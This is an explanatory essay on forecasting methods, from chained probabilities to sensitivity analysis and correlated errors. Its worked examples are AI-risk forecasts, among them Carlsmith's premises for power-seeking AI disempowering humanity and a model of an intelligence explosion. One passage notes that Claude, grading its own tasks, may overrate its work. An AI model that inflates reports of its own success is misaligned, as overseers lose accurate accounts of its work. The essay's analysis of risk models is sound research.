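In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, MIRI's Nate Soares explains why later steps deserve higher probabilities. If the first few steps on a list written in advance come true, the writer probably understood something important, so the remaining steps should seem more likely. His example of failing to make this adjustment is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith suggests that if Trump's skill as a campaigner affects every stage, a forecaster should make that skill a separate premise.

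Reluctance to give high probabilities does more damage the longer the chain is.

| Number of steps | Each step 95% | Each step 90% | Each step 80% | Each step 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 73% | 51% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 74% | 53% | 26% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 11% | 0.1% |

If the correct probability for each of ten steps is 90 per cent and a cautious forecaster says 80, multiplying them gives 11 per cent instead of 35. A forecaster who never gives a step more than 90 per cent can't give any ten-step event more than about 35 per cent, even one that is almost certain.

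Soares argues that people who want to look reasonably uncertain about every step end up near the last column of the table. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between that column's figures for three and six steps, and Soares suspects that it mostly reflects the form of the argument. The figure's position is weak evidence for this on its own, since many honest estimates would fall in the same range. Soares's own estimates are stronger evidence. He put the risk of catastrophe at 77 per cent using three premises, but got 69 per cent when he quickly assigned probabilities to all six, even though he was trying to avoid the fallacy.

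Carlsmith also tested his result by rewriting the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, for a product of 4.6 per cent. This version omits the premise about incentives and so covers slightly more scenarios, so its probability should be at least as high as the original 5.1 per cent. The discrepancy is too small to matter, but the agreement is only weak evidence for the result, because Carlsmith had already spent a long time thinking in terms of the original six premises.

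Multiplying the probabilities in any chain gives a lower bound, because the outcome could also happen by routes the chain leaves out. For example, a developer might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that Carlsmith's second premise requires. He suggested adding one or two percentage points for scenarios like this. A forecaster would add about the same amount by assuming a 95 per cent chance that at least one premise fails and a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe if so, since 2 per cent of 95 per cent is 1.9 per cent.

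A defender of these chains can reply that the chain rule is a theorem, so if the answer is wrong, at least one of the inputs is wrong. Carlsmith adds that some events require many things to happen, and that a short argument can hide this. His example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Splitting that prediction into parts is the best way to see how unlikely it is.

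This reply is correct, but a forecaster who tends to underestimate conditional probabilities will still get a worse answer from multiplying ten of them than from multiplying three, even though the multiplication rule is exact.

### Adding up too many routes

The opposite mistake is to make an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes models in which a disaster requires several conditions from those in which any one of several is enough. When all the conditions are required, the disaster can't be more likely than the least likely condition, and when one is enough, it can't be less likely than the most likely condition.

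Suppose a project could fail in five ways, each with a probability of 20 per cent. Adding these gives 100 per cent, which is too high because it counts cases with several failures more than once. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. But they may share a cause. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the company is incompetent, and each failure has an 80 per cent chance if it is and can't happen otherwise. Each failure still has a probability of 20 per cent, but the chance of at least one is only 25 per cent. A common cause therefore makes it more likely that every required step succeeds, and less likely that at least one of several alternative routes does, than if the steps or routes were independent.

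Reversing the question doesn't correct either mistake. Carlsmith also wrote his argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, any of which would be enough, and got about a 95 per cent chance of avoiding it. Since he used the complements of the same probabilities, this had to agree with his 5 per cent estimate for catastrophe. Soares recommends also writing a chain of conditions for the other outcome. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and researchers take it seriously. Probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent for these conditions would give a 22.5 per cent chance of survival.

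Carlsmith objects that humanity might survive even if at least one of the three were missing. If the chance of survival in that case were 20 per cent, the total would rise from 22.5 to 38 per cent. So a chain for survival can overlook routes to its outcome, just as a chain for catastrophe can. Writing both chains is useful because the two results should add up to 100 per cent, and if they don't, the forecaster has to look for the reason.

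Eli Lifland makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He thinks Carlsmith's framing, in which people only have to avoid a catastrophe, biases estimates downwards. He would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

### Eliciting the probabilities and checking the result

The forecaster should write down a direct estimate before splitting the event into steps. More than half of the 21 superforecasters who first reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave overall estimates that match, after rounding, the product of their probabilities for the steps. They may have calculated those estimates instead of judging them separately, in which case the agreement is not a check on the product. Good Judgment's survey asked whether, and in which direction, the product differed from the estimate the superforecasters would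 have given directly, but only after they had assigned all six probabilities.

The forecaster next chooses the steps, each of which must be necessary for the event, and their order. The chain rule works in any order, so the forecaster can choose the one that makes the conditional probabilities easiest to judge, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out. For the data centre, it is easier to estimate the chance of getting a grid connection given a permit than the chance of having had a permit given a grid connection.

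For each step, the forecaster should imagine that all the earlier ones have happened and write down the most likely explanation. One way to do this is to picture 100 data centre projects that already have a permit, a grid connection and a building, and ask how many will get their chips on time. Writing down the step's unconditional probability for comparison also helps. If the conditional and unconditional probabilities are the same for every step, either the steps are independent or the forecaster has not really imagined the earlier successes.

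When the same explanation keeps coming up, estimating the probability of the whole chain once for each case is simpler than updating at every step. The outsider would estimate it for a competent company and for an incompetent one, then average the two results, weighted by the probability of each case.

Forecasters can also ask about a step's failure. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked experts to draw up networks of linked questions about AI risk. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) turned four of the resulting questions into pairs. Forecasters estimate the probability that AI will reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100, first supposing that an earlier event happens and then supposing that it doesn't. With U for the outcome and I for the earlier event, the two answers combine as

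P(U) = P(I) × P(U | I) + P(not I) × P(U | not I)

Suppose someone gives the earlier event a 30 per cent chance, and the outcome a 10 per cent chance if that event happens and 2 per cent if it doesn't. The outcome's total probability is then 3 + 1.4, or 4.4 per cent. The 1.4 covers the ways the outcome could happen without the earlier event, which a simple chain leaves out. If the same person directly estimates the outcome at 1 per cent, their answers are inconsistent whatever chance they give the earlier event, because the total must lie between 2 and 10 per cent.

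Finally, the forecaster compares the product with the direct estimate. If they differ, it helps to calculate how probable the typical step would have to be for the chain to give the direct estimate, which for n steps is the nth root of that estimate. If the outsider's direct estimate for the data centre was 30 per cent, the five steps would have to average about 79 per cent instead of 60. The outsider might then realise that a company with a permit and a grid connection is probably competent, and raise the later probabilities. If the outsider finds no reason to raise them and no other route to the outcome, the outsider should lower the direct estimate.

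The same calculation makes the disagreement over AGI by 2043 easier to judge. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's steps have a typical probability of 58 per cent. Ten steps would need a typical probability of 79 to 92 per cent to reach the contest judges' range of 10 to 45 per cent. Someone who agrees with the judges should be able to name the steps that are that likely, or the ones that transformative AGI doesn't need.

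## Finding which factor matters most

Every factor in a pure product has an elasticity of one, so the factors that matter most are the ones forecasters know least well. A sensitivity analysis measures how much of a forecast's uncertainty comes from each factor.

A growth rate is an exception, because it enters the product once for every year. If a base quantity B grows by a multiplier m each year for five years, the forecast is B × m⁵, and a 1 per cent error in m changes it by about 5 per cent. The elasticity is 5 for m and 1 for B. If compute grows by between 4 and 6 times a year, the high rate is 1.5 times the low one, but after five years the high forecast is 7.6 times the low one. A 1.5-fold range in the base quantity would make the high forecast only 1.5 times the low one.

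### Swings and tornado charts

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one factor at a time. The forecaster sets every factor to its central value, moves one to the low end of its range and then to the high end, and records both forecasts. The difference between them is that factor's swing. The forecaster then returns the factor to its central value and repeats the process with the next one.

Acemoglu's forecast, in which AI raises TFP by 0.66 per cent over ten years, can serve as an example. The ranges below combine his values with Aghion and Bunel's, except for the low end of the labour saving, which is the 14 per cent from the customer service experiment.

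| Factor | Acemoglu's value | Range | TFP gain at low end | TFP gain at high end | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 20–60% | 0.66% | 1.99% | 3.0 |
| Labour saving | 27% | 14–40% | 0.34% | 0.98% | 2.9 |
| Profitable share | 23% | 23–50% | 0.66% | 1.44% | 2.2 |
| Labour share | 0.535 | 0.535–0.57 | 0.66% | 0.71% | 1.1 |

A tornado chart displays these results as horizontal bars, sorted from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom. Each bar runs from the lowest to the highest forecast produced by varying one factor, and a vertical line marks the central forecast. Here the line would be at 0.66 per cent, and three of the four bars would extend only to the right of it. A lopsided chart is a sign that the central forecast uses values from one end of the published range.

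The order of the bars can depend on the scale. In percentage points, the profitable share has a larger swing than the labour saving (0.78 against 0.64), but as a ratio its swing is smaller. The ratio depends only on the two ends of the factor's range, while the difference in percentage points also depends on where the central value lies between them. For a product, a logarithmic axis is better, with the length of each bar showing the factor's range in log points.

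### Break-even values

A break-even value is the value of a factor at which a conclusion changes. If the forecast is Y and the conclusion changes at Y\*, the break-even value of a factor m is

m\* = m × (Y\* / Y)

Suppose a finance ministry would change its plans if AI were going to raise TFP by 0.5 percentage points a year, or about 5 per cent over ten years. That is 7.5 times Acemoglu's forecast. An error in only one factor couldn't explain a gap that large, because the exposed share would have to be 150 per cent, the profitable share 173 per cent or the labour saving 203 per cent, and none of these can exceed 100 per cent. Errors in all three together could explain it. The forecast would reach the ministry's threshold if the factors were 39, 45 and 53 per cent respectively, and Aghion and Bunel's values of 60, 50 and 40 per cent would take it higher still.

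In other forecasts, the answer depends on a single factor. Suppose a capability requires 1,000 times today's effective compute, and someone claims that developers will reach that level within two years. Effective compute would have to grow 31.6-fold a year, the square root of 1,000. If physical compute grows fivefold a year, algorithmic progress has to contribute the remaining 6.3-fold. The claim holds under the published central estimate of 10-fold algorithmic progress a year, narrowly fails under the 6-fold estimate, and clearly fails under the 3-fold estimate.

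Calculating a break-even value doesn't require a range for the factor. Readers who disagree about how fast algorithms improve can each compare 6.3 with their own estimate.

### What changing one factor at a time misses

Raising the exposed share alone to 60 per cent adds 1.33 percentage points to Acemoglu's forecast, and raising the profitable share alone to 50 per cent adds 0.78. These gains sum to 2.11 points, but raising both shares together adds 3.67. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of changing two factors together differs from the sum of their separate effects. With all four factors at the high end, the forecast is 6.8 per cent, more than three times the highest forecast in the table.

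In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) object to one-at-a-time analysis because it never tests such combinations. They picture the possible values of three factors as a cube with the central forecast in the middle. Moving one factor at a time reaches the centre of each face but never a corner, so every point tested lies within the sphere that just touches the faces. That sphere fills about half of the cube. With ten factors, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25 per cent of the equivalent cube, so the method leaves almost all of the space unexplored. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* had introduced this argument earlier.

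Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from many fields. About 34 per cent changed one factor at a time and 41 per cent changed factors together, while the rest had no sensitivity analysis or used an unclear method. Changing one factor at a time is enough when a model is linear, meaning each input always has the same effect whatever the values of the others. They could confirm linearity for fewer than a tenth of the models.

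They suggest that changing one factor at a time is so popular partly because it is easy to interpret, since any change in the result must come from the factor that moved. Moving many factors at once is also more likely to crash a complicated model, and it can produce a range so wide that the model's owner would prefer not to publish it.

The 99.75 per cent figure overstates the problem for a pure product. A product is linear in logarithms, so a factor's swing in log points is the same whatever values the other factors take. The swings of Acemoglu's four factors are 1.10, 1.05, 0.78 and 0.06 log points. They add up to 2.99 log points, which is the full 20-fold range from the lowest combination (0.34 per cent) to the highest (6.8 per cent). Many corners of the cube are also very unlikely, since they require every factor to be extreme at once. The objection is much stronger when the forecast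 includes a limit or a threshold, because taking logarithms doesn't remove the interactions those create.

### Monte Carlo simulation

A Monte Carlo simulation varies all the factors together. The forecaster gives each factor a probability distribution, and a computer draws a random value from each one and multiplies the values. After thousands of draws, the results give a median, a 90 per cent range and the share of draws above any threshold. Plotting the results against the values of one factor gives a first impression of how much that factor matters. The points form a narrow band if it matters a lot and a shapeless cloud if it matters little.

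More draws reduce only the simulation's random error. If about half of 10,000 draws exceed a threshold, that share has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, which falls to 0.1 points with 200,000 draws. The input distributions are just as doubtful in both cases, so it is worth running the simulation again with a different distribution for the most doubtful input. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* does this by including both a standard simulation with 10,000 draws and one with a more aggressive distribution for the compute that would automate all productive tasks.

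A product of independent lognormal factors doesn't need a simulation, because the variances of the logarithms add. The 90 per cent range of a bell curve extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the middle, or 3.29 in total. The standard deviation of a factor's logarithm is therefore

σ = ln(high / low) / 3.29

The divisor is 2.56 for an 80 per cent range and 3.92 for a 95 per cent range. Each factor's share of the variance is its σ² divided by the sum of σ² across all factors.

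Suppose a forecaster's 90 per cent range for yearly growth is 4 to 6 times for compute and 1.5 to 10 times for algorithms. The range for algorithms is wide enough to include the main estimates of progress at the frontier.

| | 90% range, times a year | σ | σ² | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4 to 6 | 0.123 | 0.015 | 4% |
| Algorithms | 1.5 to 10 | 0.577 | 0.332 | 96% |
| Effective compute | 7.2 to 50 | 0.590 | 0.348 | 100% |

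The median forecast is that effective compute grows 19-fold a year, with a range of 7.2–50. Learning that compute grows exactly 4.9-fold, the middle of its range, would barely narrow the forecast, to 7.3–49. Learning that algorithms improve exactly 3.9-fold would narrow it to 15–23. A limited research budget would therefore be better spent on measuring algorithms, provided that better measurements are possible.

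A tornado chart would make the difference between the two factors look smaller. Algorithms account for 82 per cent of their combined swing in log points but 96 per cent of the variance, because variance squares distances from the mean.

The shares also depend on the ranges, which are judgments. Algorithms would account for 83 per cent of the variance if their range were Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' original interval of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, and 99 per cent if it were Anson Ho's later range of 2 to 50. Algorithms come first in every case, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact share.

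Forecasters can also choose ranges to get the result they want, and Saltelli and colleagues advise checking whether anyone has inflated or deflated them. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call for independent groups to test influential AI forecasts, partly through transparent sensitivity analyses. For that to work, forecasters have to publish the source of each range as well as the final shares.

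A factor can be important even if it accounts for little of the variance. Compute's growth rate is large and fairly well known, so in this example it supplies 54 per cent of the growth, measured in log points, but only 4 per cent of the uncertainty. If compute stopped growing, the forecast would fall from 19-fold growth a year to 3.9-fold. A government deciding what to regulate may care more about that effect than about which factor is hardest to measure.

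### The Sobol index

The first-order Sobol index extends the idea of a variance share to any formula. It is the share of a result's variance that learning one input exactly would be expected to remove:

Sᵢ = 1 − E[Var(Y | xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Var(Y) is the variance of the result when every input is uncertain. Var(Y | xᵢ) is the variance that remains once the forecaster knows input xᵢ, and E averages this over all the values xᵢ might have. A simple method for estimating the index fixes one input at a random value, draws the others many times and calculates the variance of the results. It repeats this for many values of the fixed input and averages the variances. Faster methods reuse the same draws for several inputs.

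For the logarithm of effective compute, the indices are the shares in the table, 4 and 96 per cent. For effective compute itself, they are about 4 and 95 per cent, and the remaining 1 per cent comes from the interaction between the factors. The interaction's share is larger when more than one factor is very uncertain. If compute growth also had a range of 1.5 to 10, each factor would have an index of 42 per cent, leaving 16 per cent for the interaction.

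Interactions matter most when the result is a yes or a no. Suppose a player wins a prize only if two fair coins both land heads. The chance of winning is 1/4, so the variance is 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16. If the player sees one coin land tails, the prize is lost and no variance remains. If that coin lands heads, the chance of winning is 1/2 and the variance is 1/4. The average remaining variance is 1/8, so seeing one coin removes a third of the variance on average. Each coin therefore has an index of 1/3. The remaining third is the interaction, which the player resolves only by seeing both coins.

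### Tadepalli's intelligence explosion model

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, applies the Sobol index to a yes-or-no forecast about AI. The forecast concerns a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research make progress accelerate and keep accelerating, even with no growth in computing power or human staff. In Tadepalli's model, this happens only if two ratios are both greater than one, because neither can make up for the other:

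efficiency ratio = g_E / g_R

capability ratio = (k × s × g_H) / ((1 − ε) × g_R)

Both ratios compare a kind of progress with g_R, the growth in research labour over the same period. Tadepalli estimates g_R from staff numbers at leading AI companies. These numbers have grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86 log points.

The numerator of the efficiency ratio, g_E, is the growth in how much research a given amount of compute can do on tasks that AI already performs. Its central value is 0.92 log points a year, so the efficiency ratio is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. In the model, each doubling of cumulative research effort then makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, only slightly more than the doubling needed to sustain the next round of progress.

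The capability ratio depends on how quickly the share of research that only humans can do is shrinking. Nobody has measured that share, so Tadepalli infers how fast it is shrinking from time horizons on software and research tasks, measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The horizon's growth rate is g_H, and s is the part of this growth that comes from better software. Only this part counts, because an explosion with fixed compute could not rely on the rest. The number k describes how research work divides between short and long tasks. At its central value of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs humans. The elasticity of substitution between research tasks is ε. The central values give a capability ratio of 3.45.

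The table shows how much each input changes the two ratios when the others stay at their central values. It also lists each input's Sobol index for whether an explosion occurs.

| Input | Central value | Range | Efficiency ratio across the range | Capability ratio across the range | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, g_E | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 0.5 to 2.3 | no effect | 45% |
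| Research labour growth, g_R | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 1.4 to 0.8 | 4.6 to 2.6 | 11% |
| Distribution of task lengths, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | no effect | 1.4 to 4.9 | 2% |
| Elasticity of substitution, ε | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | no effect | 1.3 to 7.9 | 2% |
| Software share, s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | no effect | 2.3 to 5.3 | 1% |
| Time horizon growth, g_H | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | no effect | 2.8 to 4.2 | 0% |

The efficiency ratio is close to its break-even value of one. It falls to one if efficiency growth is 0.86 instead of 0.92, which is 6 to 7 per cent lower, or if research labour growth is 0.92 instead of 0.86. Both values are well inside the ranges for those inputs. No single input can bring the capability ratio down to one, but it falls to 0.54 if k is 0.52 and ε is 0 at the same time. A tornado chart would not show this because it varies one input at a time.

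Tadepalli drew the six inputs 200,000 times. The efficiency ratio exceeded one in 56 per cent of draws, the capability ratio in 85 per cent, and both, which an explosion requires, in 49 per cent. Only efficiency fell short in 37 per cent of draws, only capability in 7 per cent, and both in the other 7 per cent. The median capability ratio was 2.01, compared with 3.45 from the central values, mainly because the central values of k and ε are towards the high ends of their ranges. The calculation with central values therefore makes capability look less likely to fall short than the simulation does.

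The simulation draws the inputs independently, but the two ratios still move together because each draw uses the same research labour growth in both denominators. Slower growth raises both ratios. If the ratios were independent, the joint share would be about 48 per cent (56 per cent times 85 per cent), so the shared denominator raises it only slightly. The shared denominator has a larger effect on the ranking of the inputs. Research labour growth has the second-highest Sobol index despite its fairly narrow range, partly because it affects both ratios.

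The width of a range is a poor guide to importance here. The elasticity of substitution can move the capability ratio by a factor of almost six, more than any other input moves either ratio, yet its index is only 2 per cent. The capability ratio is usually high enough whatever the elasticity is, so learning the elasticity rarely changes the answer.

Learning the efficiency growth rate alone would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 per cent. The remaining 31 per cent comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs, as with the two coins. For example, a moderate rate of efficiency growth is enough for an explosion if research labour grows slowly, but not if research labour grows quickly. Once someone had learned the other five inputs, the remaining 76 per cent of the uncertainty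 would depend entirely on efficiency growth.

Tadepalli also grouped the draws by efficiency growth. None of the draws in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent in the fastest fifth.

The 45 per cent may even be too low, because Tadepalli's distribution for efficiency growth leaves out the disagreement between its four sources. Tadepalli gave half the weight to an estimate of 1.17 log points a year, based on the falling cost of running models, and a sixth each to estimates from text prediction (0.99), image recognition (0.92) and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (0.09). The last is so low because it counts only improvements that help equally at every scale. Tadepalli set the width of the distribution by averaging the uncertainty within each source. As a result, 0.09 is almost six standard deviations below the median, and the simulation practically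 never draws a value that low.

The choice of weights also matters. Dropping the lowest estimate and keeping the other weights in proportion would raise efficiency growth from 0.92 to 1.08, and the efficiency ratio from 1.07 to 1.26. This changes the ratio by much more than the 6 or 7 per cent that separates an explosion from no explosion.

### Why 49 per cent is not a probability

The 49 per cent is the share of draws that produce an intelligence explosion when the inputs come from distributions chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. Nobody has estimated the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, for instance, so the simulation treats every value from 0 to 0.83 as equally likely. That is a reasonable way to test whether the elasticity matters, but few people would believe that all those values are equally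 likely.

A share near one half can also occur just because the central estimate is near the threshold. If efficiency growth were twice as uncertain on a logarithmic scale, the share of draws in which the efficiency ratio exceeds one would fall only from 56 per cent to about 53 per cent.

The simulation also assumes that the model is correct. The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, and a shortage could prevent an explosion. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as merely more efficient, though such AI could make an explosion more likely. Drawing more samples of the six inputs can't reveal either error. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), another simulation of AI progress, similarly warns that no model of this kind deserves complete trust.

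The overall probability of an explosion depends on how much one trusts the model and how likely an explosion is if the model is wrong. If someone gives the model a 60 per cent chance of being roughly right, accepts its 49 per cent chance of an explosion in that case, and assumes a 20 per cent chance otherwise, their overall probability is 0.6 × 49 + 0.4 × 20, or about 37 per cent. The 60 and 20 per cent are invented, and none of the study's Sobol indices cover the uncertainty about them.

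### Expert estimates and the delta index

When there is little data on the factors, the ranges have to come from experts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine models of cyberattacks that the research organisation SaferAI developed. Each one multiplies four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

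Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how these factors would change for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms if attackers had AI that could complete particular benchmark tasks. For each factor, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated everything again. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts to cover the other attacks.

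The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues note that this could be because a probability can't exceed one. That limit also restricts how much a probability can change the product. If an attack already succeeds 40 per cent of the time, AI can multiply that factor by at most 2.5, but it could multiply the number of attackers by ten. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

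To measure each factor's contribution to the uncertainty, the researchers used Borgonovo's delta index. It compares the whole distribution of the result before and after the forecaster learns one input:

δᵢ = ½ × E[area between the two distribution curves]

The area is 0 if learning the input changes nothing and 2 if the curves don't overlap, so the index runs from 0 to 1. In the earlier example, the index is roughly 0.7 for algorithms and 0.07 for compute. Unlike Sobol indices for independent inputs, delta indices don't divide up a total of 100 per cent.

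The delta index suits products because they often have a few extremely high results, which can dominate the variance and therefore the Sobol index. The delta index also stays the same if the forecaster replaces the result with its logarithm, so the forecaster doesn't need to choose a scale.

In the nine cyber models, all four factors contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty. This is a little surprising, given how much the human experts disagreed about quantities. The contributions may be similar because most of the estimates came from Claude, whose invented experts disagreed with one another less than the human experts did. On the one attack that both groups assessed, Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. If Claude's ranges for the quantities were also too narrow, the indices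 would understate how much those factors matter.

In each draw, the simulation also takes all the factors from the same expert, so that a pessimist's estimates stay together. This makes the inputs correlated, so the index for one factor can partly reflect the effects of the others. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

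## Allowing for errors that move together

A simulation that draws every factor independently assumes that finding an error in one factor would give no information about the others. The simulated range is too narrow if the errors tend to go in the same direction, and too wide if they tend to go in opposite directions.

### How correlation changes the range

The variance of a product's logarithm is

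Var(ln Y) = Σ σᵢ² + 2 Σ ρᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of factor i, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the logarithms of factors i and j. The first sum runs over every factor and the second over every pair. When the errors are independent, the second sum is zero.

Suppose a forecaster knows each of three factors to within a factor of 3, meaning that the 90 per cent range for each runs from a third of its median to three times its median. Each σ is then ln 3 / 1.645, or 0.67. If every pair of factors has the same correlation ρ, the formula reduces to σ² × (3 + 6ρ), and the forecaster knows the product to within a factor of 3^√(3 + 6ρ). The table shows the results for lognormal factors whose product has a median of 100.

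| Correlation between each pair | Product known to within | 90% range | Mean | Chance of exceeding 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 3.3 times | 30 to 333 | 131 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 6.7 times | 15 to 670 | 195 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 14.7 times | 7 to 1,475 | 381 | 8.0% |
| 1 | 27 times | 4 to 2,700 | 744 | 12.5% |

The median is the same in every row, so someone who reports only a central estimate would not notice the correlation. *Improvements on the Development of Correlated Input Variables for Monte Carlo Simulation* (Henke, 2021) describes the same pattern in cost estimates, where a wrong correlation generally causes larger errors the further a result is from the 50 per cent confidence level.

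Weak correlations between errors can matter a lot in a long product, because ten factors make 45 pairs while three factors make only three. If a forecaster knows each of ten factors to within a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of 32. A correlation of 0.2 between every pair of errors raises that to about 335.

Correlation also changes the mean:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

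This is the covariance rule from the economic forecasts, but the averages (E) are now taken over a forecaster's uncertainty. Suppose X and Y are each equally likely to be 1 or 3, so each has a mean of 2. If they are independent, the mean of their product is 4. If they are always equal, the product is either 1 or 9, with a mean of 5, so the covariance is 1. If one is 3 whenever the other is 1, the product is always 3 and the covariance is −1.

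### Why errors move together

*Parameter Estimation for Multivariate Probability Distributions*, a textbook chapter on simulation, treats dependence between variables as normal in economic models because most economic variables are correlated. In AI forecasts, errors in the estimates of different factors can be correlated even when the factors themselves are largely unrelated.

Errors in two factors can move together when both rely on the same data or the same judge. In Anthropic's revised productivity forecast, Claude estimated how much time it saved on each task and judged whether it had succeeded. If Claude overrates its own work, both factors are too high.

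Errors can also move together because one optimist or pessimist chose every value, as often happened with the Drake equation. Asking several people helps only if the simulation keeps each person's answers together, as Murray and colleagues did in their cyber models. If it combines one person's estimate of spending growth with another's of algorithmic progress, it mixes optimists with pessimists and makes extreme outcomes look less likely than they are.

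### Growth measured as a residual

Errors can also cancel. Algorithmic progress is hard to observe directly, so researchers sometimes estimate total progress and subtract the growth in compute, with both measured in log points. What remains is a residual. Ho, Denain and colleagues' estimate of frontier efficiency is partly of this kind, since they credit a model's methods and data with whatever part of its capability score its training compute does not explain. With total progress G and compute growth c, algorithmic progress is

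a = G − c

If the estimate of c is too high by 0.2 log points, the estimate of a is too low by 0.2, and their sum is still right.

Suppose researchers estimate that effective compute grows 15-fold a year, to within a factor of 1.2, and that physical compute grows fivefold, to within a factor of 1.5. Algorithms must then contribute a factor of 3. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the range for algorithms is 1.9 to 4.7.

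Multiplying compute by algorithms gives back the original 15, with a range of 12.5 to 18. A forecaster who treats the two factors as independent would get a range of 8 to 27, but the correct correlation between them is about −0.9.

The errors cancel fully only if compute keeps growing at its past rate, and then the forecaster could have extrapolated the total without splitting it. If compute stops growing, the forecast depends on algorithms alone, whose growth the forecaster knows only to within a factor of 1.56. If compute grows at half its past rate in log points, half of the error in c remains, and the forecaster knows the total to within a factor of 1.3.

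The forecaster must also use the same compute estimate in both places. If they replace it with another organisation's figure but keep the old residual, the errors no longer cancel.

### Bates's "Dissolving AI Risk"

Alex Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* applied the method that Sandberg and colleagues had used on the Drake equation to Carlsmith's premises about AI catastrophe. Independent draws had a large effect in this analysis. The essay won a third prize in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, though the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays.

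Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey asked about a modified version of Carlsmith's argument that assumed someone invents AGI, set no deadline for the catastrophe, and excluded disasters that people deliberately cause with AI.

| Step, given AGI and the steps before it | Average, everyone | Average, experts |
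|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| AI with the intended goals is at first much harder to build than AI that lacks them but looks attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
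| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct estimate | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer to each question at random and multiply the six answers. After 5,000 repetitions, the geometric mean of the results was 1.6 per cent. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. Bates took the geometric mean of the odds and converted it back to a probability.) About 51 per cent of the results were below 3 per cent, and about 5 per cent were 50 per cent or higher.

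Bates concluded from this that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent. Bates originally wrote the essay for the Future Fund, a grant-maker that had put the risk at 15 per cent and had said an estimate of 3 per cent would greatly change its plans.

Bates's explanation is that a high answer can't make up for a very low one. Four answers of 60 per cent and one of 10 per cent multiply to about 1.3 per cent, and even a last answer of 100 per cent can't raise that. The effect depends on people disagreeing widely. When Bates varied Carlsmith's own probabilities by no more than 1 per cent, the result stayed close to Carlsmith's original 5 per cent.

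The geometric mean also depends heavily on extreme answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, it rose from 1.6 to about 7 per cent. With only the experts' answers, 35 to 40 per cent of the results were very low, compared with about half in the main analysis.

### Did uncertainty lower the risk?

In a simpler chain of four steps, each with a probability of exactly 50 per cent, the product is 6.25 per cent. If each step's probability is instead equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent, independently of the others, the average for each step is still 50 per cent, but the median and the geometric mean of the product both fall to 0.8 per cent. The arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) remains 6.25 per cent.

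This follows from the formula for E[XY], because independent factors have zero covariance. Independent uncertainty can lower the median or the geometric mean of a product arbitrarily far, but it never changes the arithmetic mean.

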